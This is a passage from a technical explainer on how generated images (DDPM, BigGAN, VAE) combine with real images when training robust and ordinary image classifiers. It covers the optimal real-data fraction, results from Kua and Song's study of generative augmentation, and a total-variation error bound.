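If the generator copies the average of the real samples and adds an unrelated error of its own, then C = R and α\* = 1, so generated samples are useless no matter how many there are. If the generator instead uses the real samples so well that their average adds only noise, then C = G and α\* = 0, so the real samples are useless once the generator has learned from them.

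DDPM seems to fall between these extremes, because mixing its images with real ones works better than using either kind alone.

Even with shared errors, the squared error is a parabola in α. Its lowest point is closer to whichever extreme does better, and the losses at the two extremes show how much closer. If losses in robust accuracy followed the same shape, then

(1 − α\*) / α\* = √(loss with real images only ÷ loss with generated images only)

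For DDPM, the losses relative to the best mixture are 6.29 and 2.30 points, so the formula gives α\* ≈ 0.38. The published best value is almost certainly 0.3. For the certified CIFAR-10 classifiers of Hu and colleagues, the formula gives 0.36, while the best tested value was 0.25. Both estimates are about 0.1 too high. For BigGAN, the formula gives 0.74. Nobody has published a number for its best α, but the true value is probably somewhat lower than 0.74 and still above one half.

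An experiment could measure the effect of shared errors by splitting CIFAR-10 into two halves and training a generator on one. Researchers would then train two classifiers on a mix of generated and real images, with the real images coming from the generator's half for the first classifier and from the other half for the second. If the second classifier were much more robust, shared errors would be limiting the value of real images in the usual recipes.

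### What a generator can add without new data

A generator trained only on the classifier's own training set has no other source of information. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) studied how its images can still help. They used ordinary rather than adversarial training, with four generators, four classifiers and six datasets.

The researchers added between 0.2 and 8 generated images for each real one, which lowered the real fraction from 0.83 to 0.11. As a control, they added the same number of transformed copies of real images. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. ViT and Swin-T are vision transformers, and ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-V2 are convolutional networks.

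| Classifier | Real images only | One VAE image per real one | One DDPM image per real one | One transformed copy per real one | Eight DDPM images per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 82.52% | 82.55% | 86.32% | 85.77% | 91.94% |
| ViT | 85.44% | 85.50% | 88.82% | 87.60% | 93.31% |
| Swin-T | 87.67% | 87.64% | 90.56% | 89.73% | 93.41% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.85% | 93.38% | 94.51% | 95.11% | 94.74% |

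Three of the classifiers gained a lot from DDPM images. Part of the gain comes from longer training, because Kua and Song fixed the number of passes through the combined set. With eight generated images per real one, a classifier received nine times as many weight updates as with real images alone. The transformed copies control for this. When one image was added per real one, transformed copies gave these three classifiers between 64% and 86% of the gain from DDPM images. Much of the benefit in ordinary training therefore doesn't require a generator.

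ResNet-18, which was already the most accurate, did not benefit from DDPM images. Kua and Song point out that the gain can't exceed the difference between a classifier's current error and the lowest error its type of network can achieve. Adversarially trained classifiers probably have more room to improve, since without generated images a WRN-28-10 misclassifies about 46% of CIFAR-10 test images under attack. That may be why generated images help them so much.

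Kua and Song also derive a limit on the error. In terms of the real fraction, and leaving out constant factors, its two easiest terms to interpret are

2(1 − α) · TV + √(α/n)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions assign to the same set of images. Lowering α increases the penalty for unrealistic images but reduces the penalty for a small training set.

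Generated images can lower this sum on CIFAR-10 only if TV is below about 0.0024, however small the real fraction. Kua and Song estimated minimum values for TV from the difference in their classifiers' performance on real and generated images: 0.10 for DDPM, 0.77 for the VAE, and 0.03 and 0.06 for the other two generators. By this measure, none of the generators should have helped, yet three classifiers improved by up to 9 points with DDPM images. The limit is too loose to explain these gains, though the VAE, which had the highest estimated TV, did help least.

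The same estimates show that a smaller real dataset also makes the generator worse. When Kua and Song trained DDPM on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, its minimum distance rose from 0.10 to 0.28. A test of how dataset size affects the best α would therefore have to keep the generator fixed, because fewer real images would favor a lower α while a worse generator would favor a higher one.

Anything the generator adds must come from its architecture and training objective, which favor some kinds of image over others and so amount to assumptions about what images look like. Kua and Song could not separate the value of these assumptions from the value of presenting the training set in a new form. If the assumptions are right, the generator can fill gaps between training images with plausible new ones. But wrong assumptions may give every generated image the same faults, and generating more images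 doesn't remove them. Real images don't have these faults, which would explain why they remain useful even when generated images are almost unlimited.

In adversarial training, the generator's assumptions seem to improve robustness more than simple image transformations do. CutMix raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained only on real images by 3.06 points, about half of the 6.29 points that DDPM images added.
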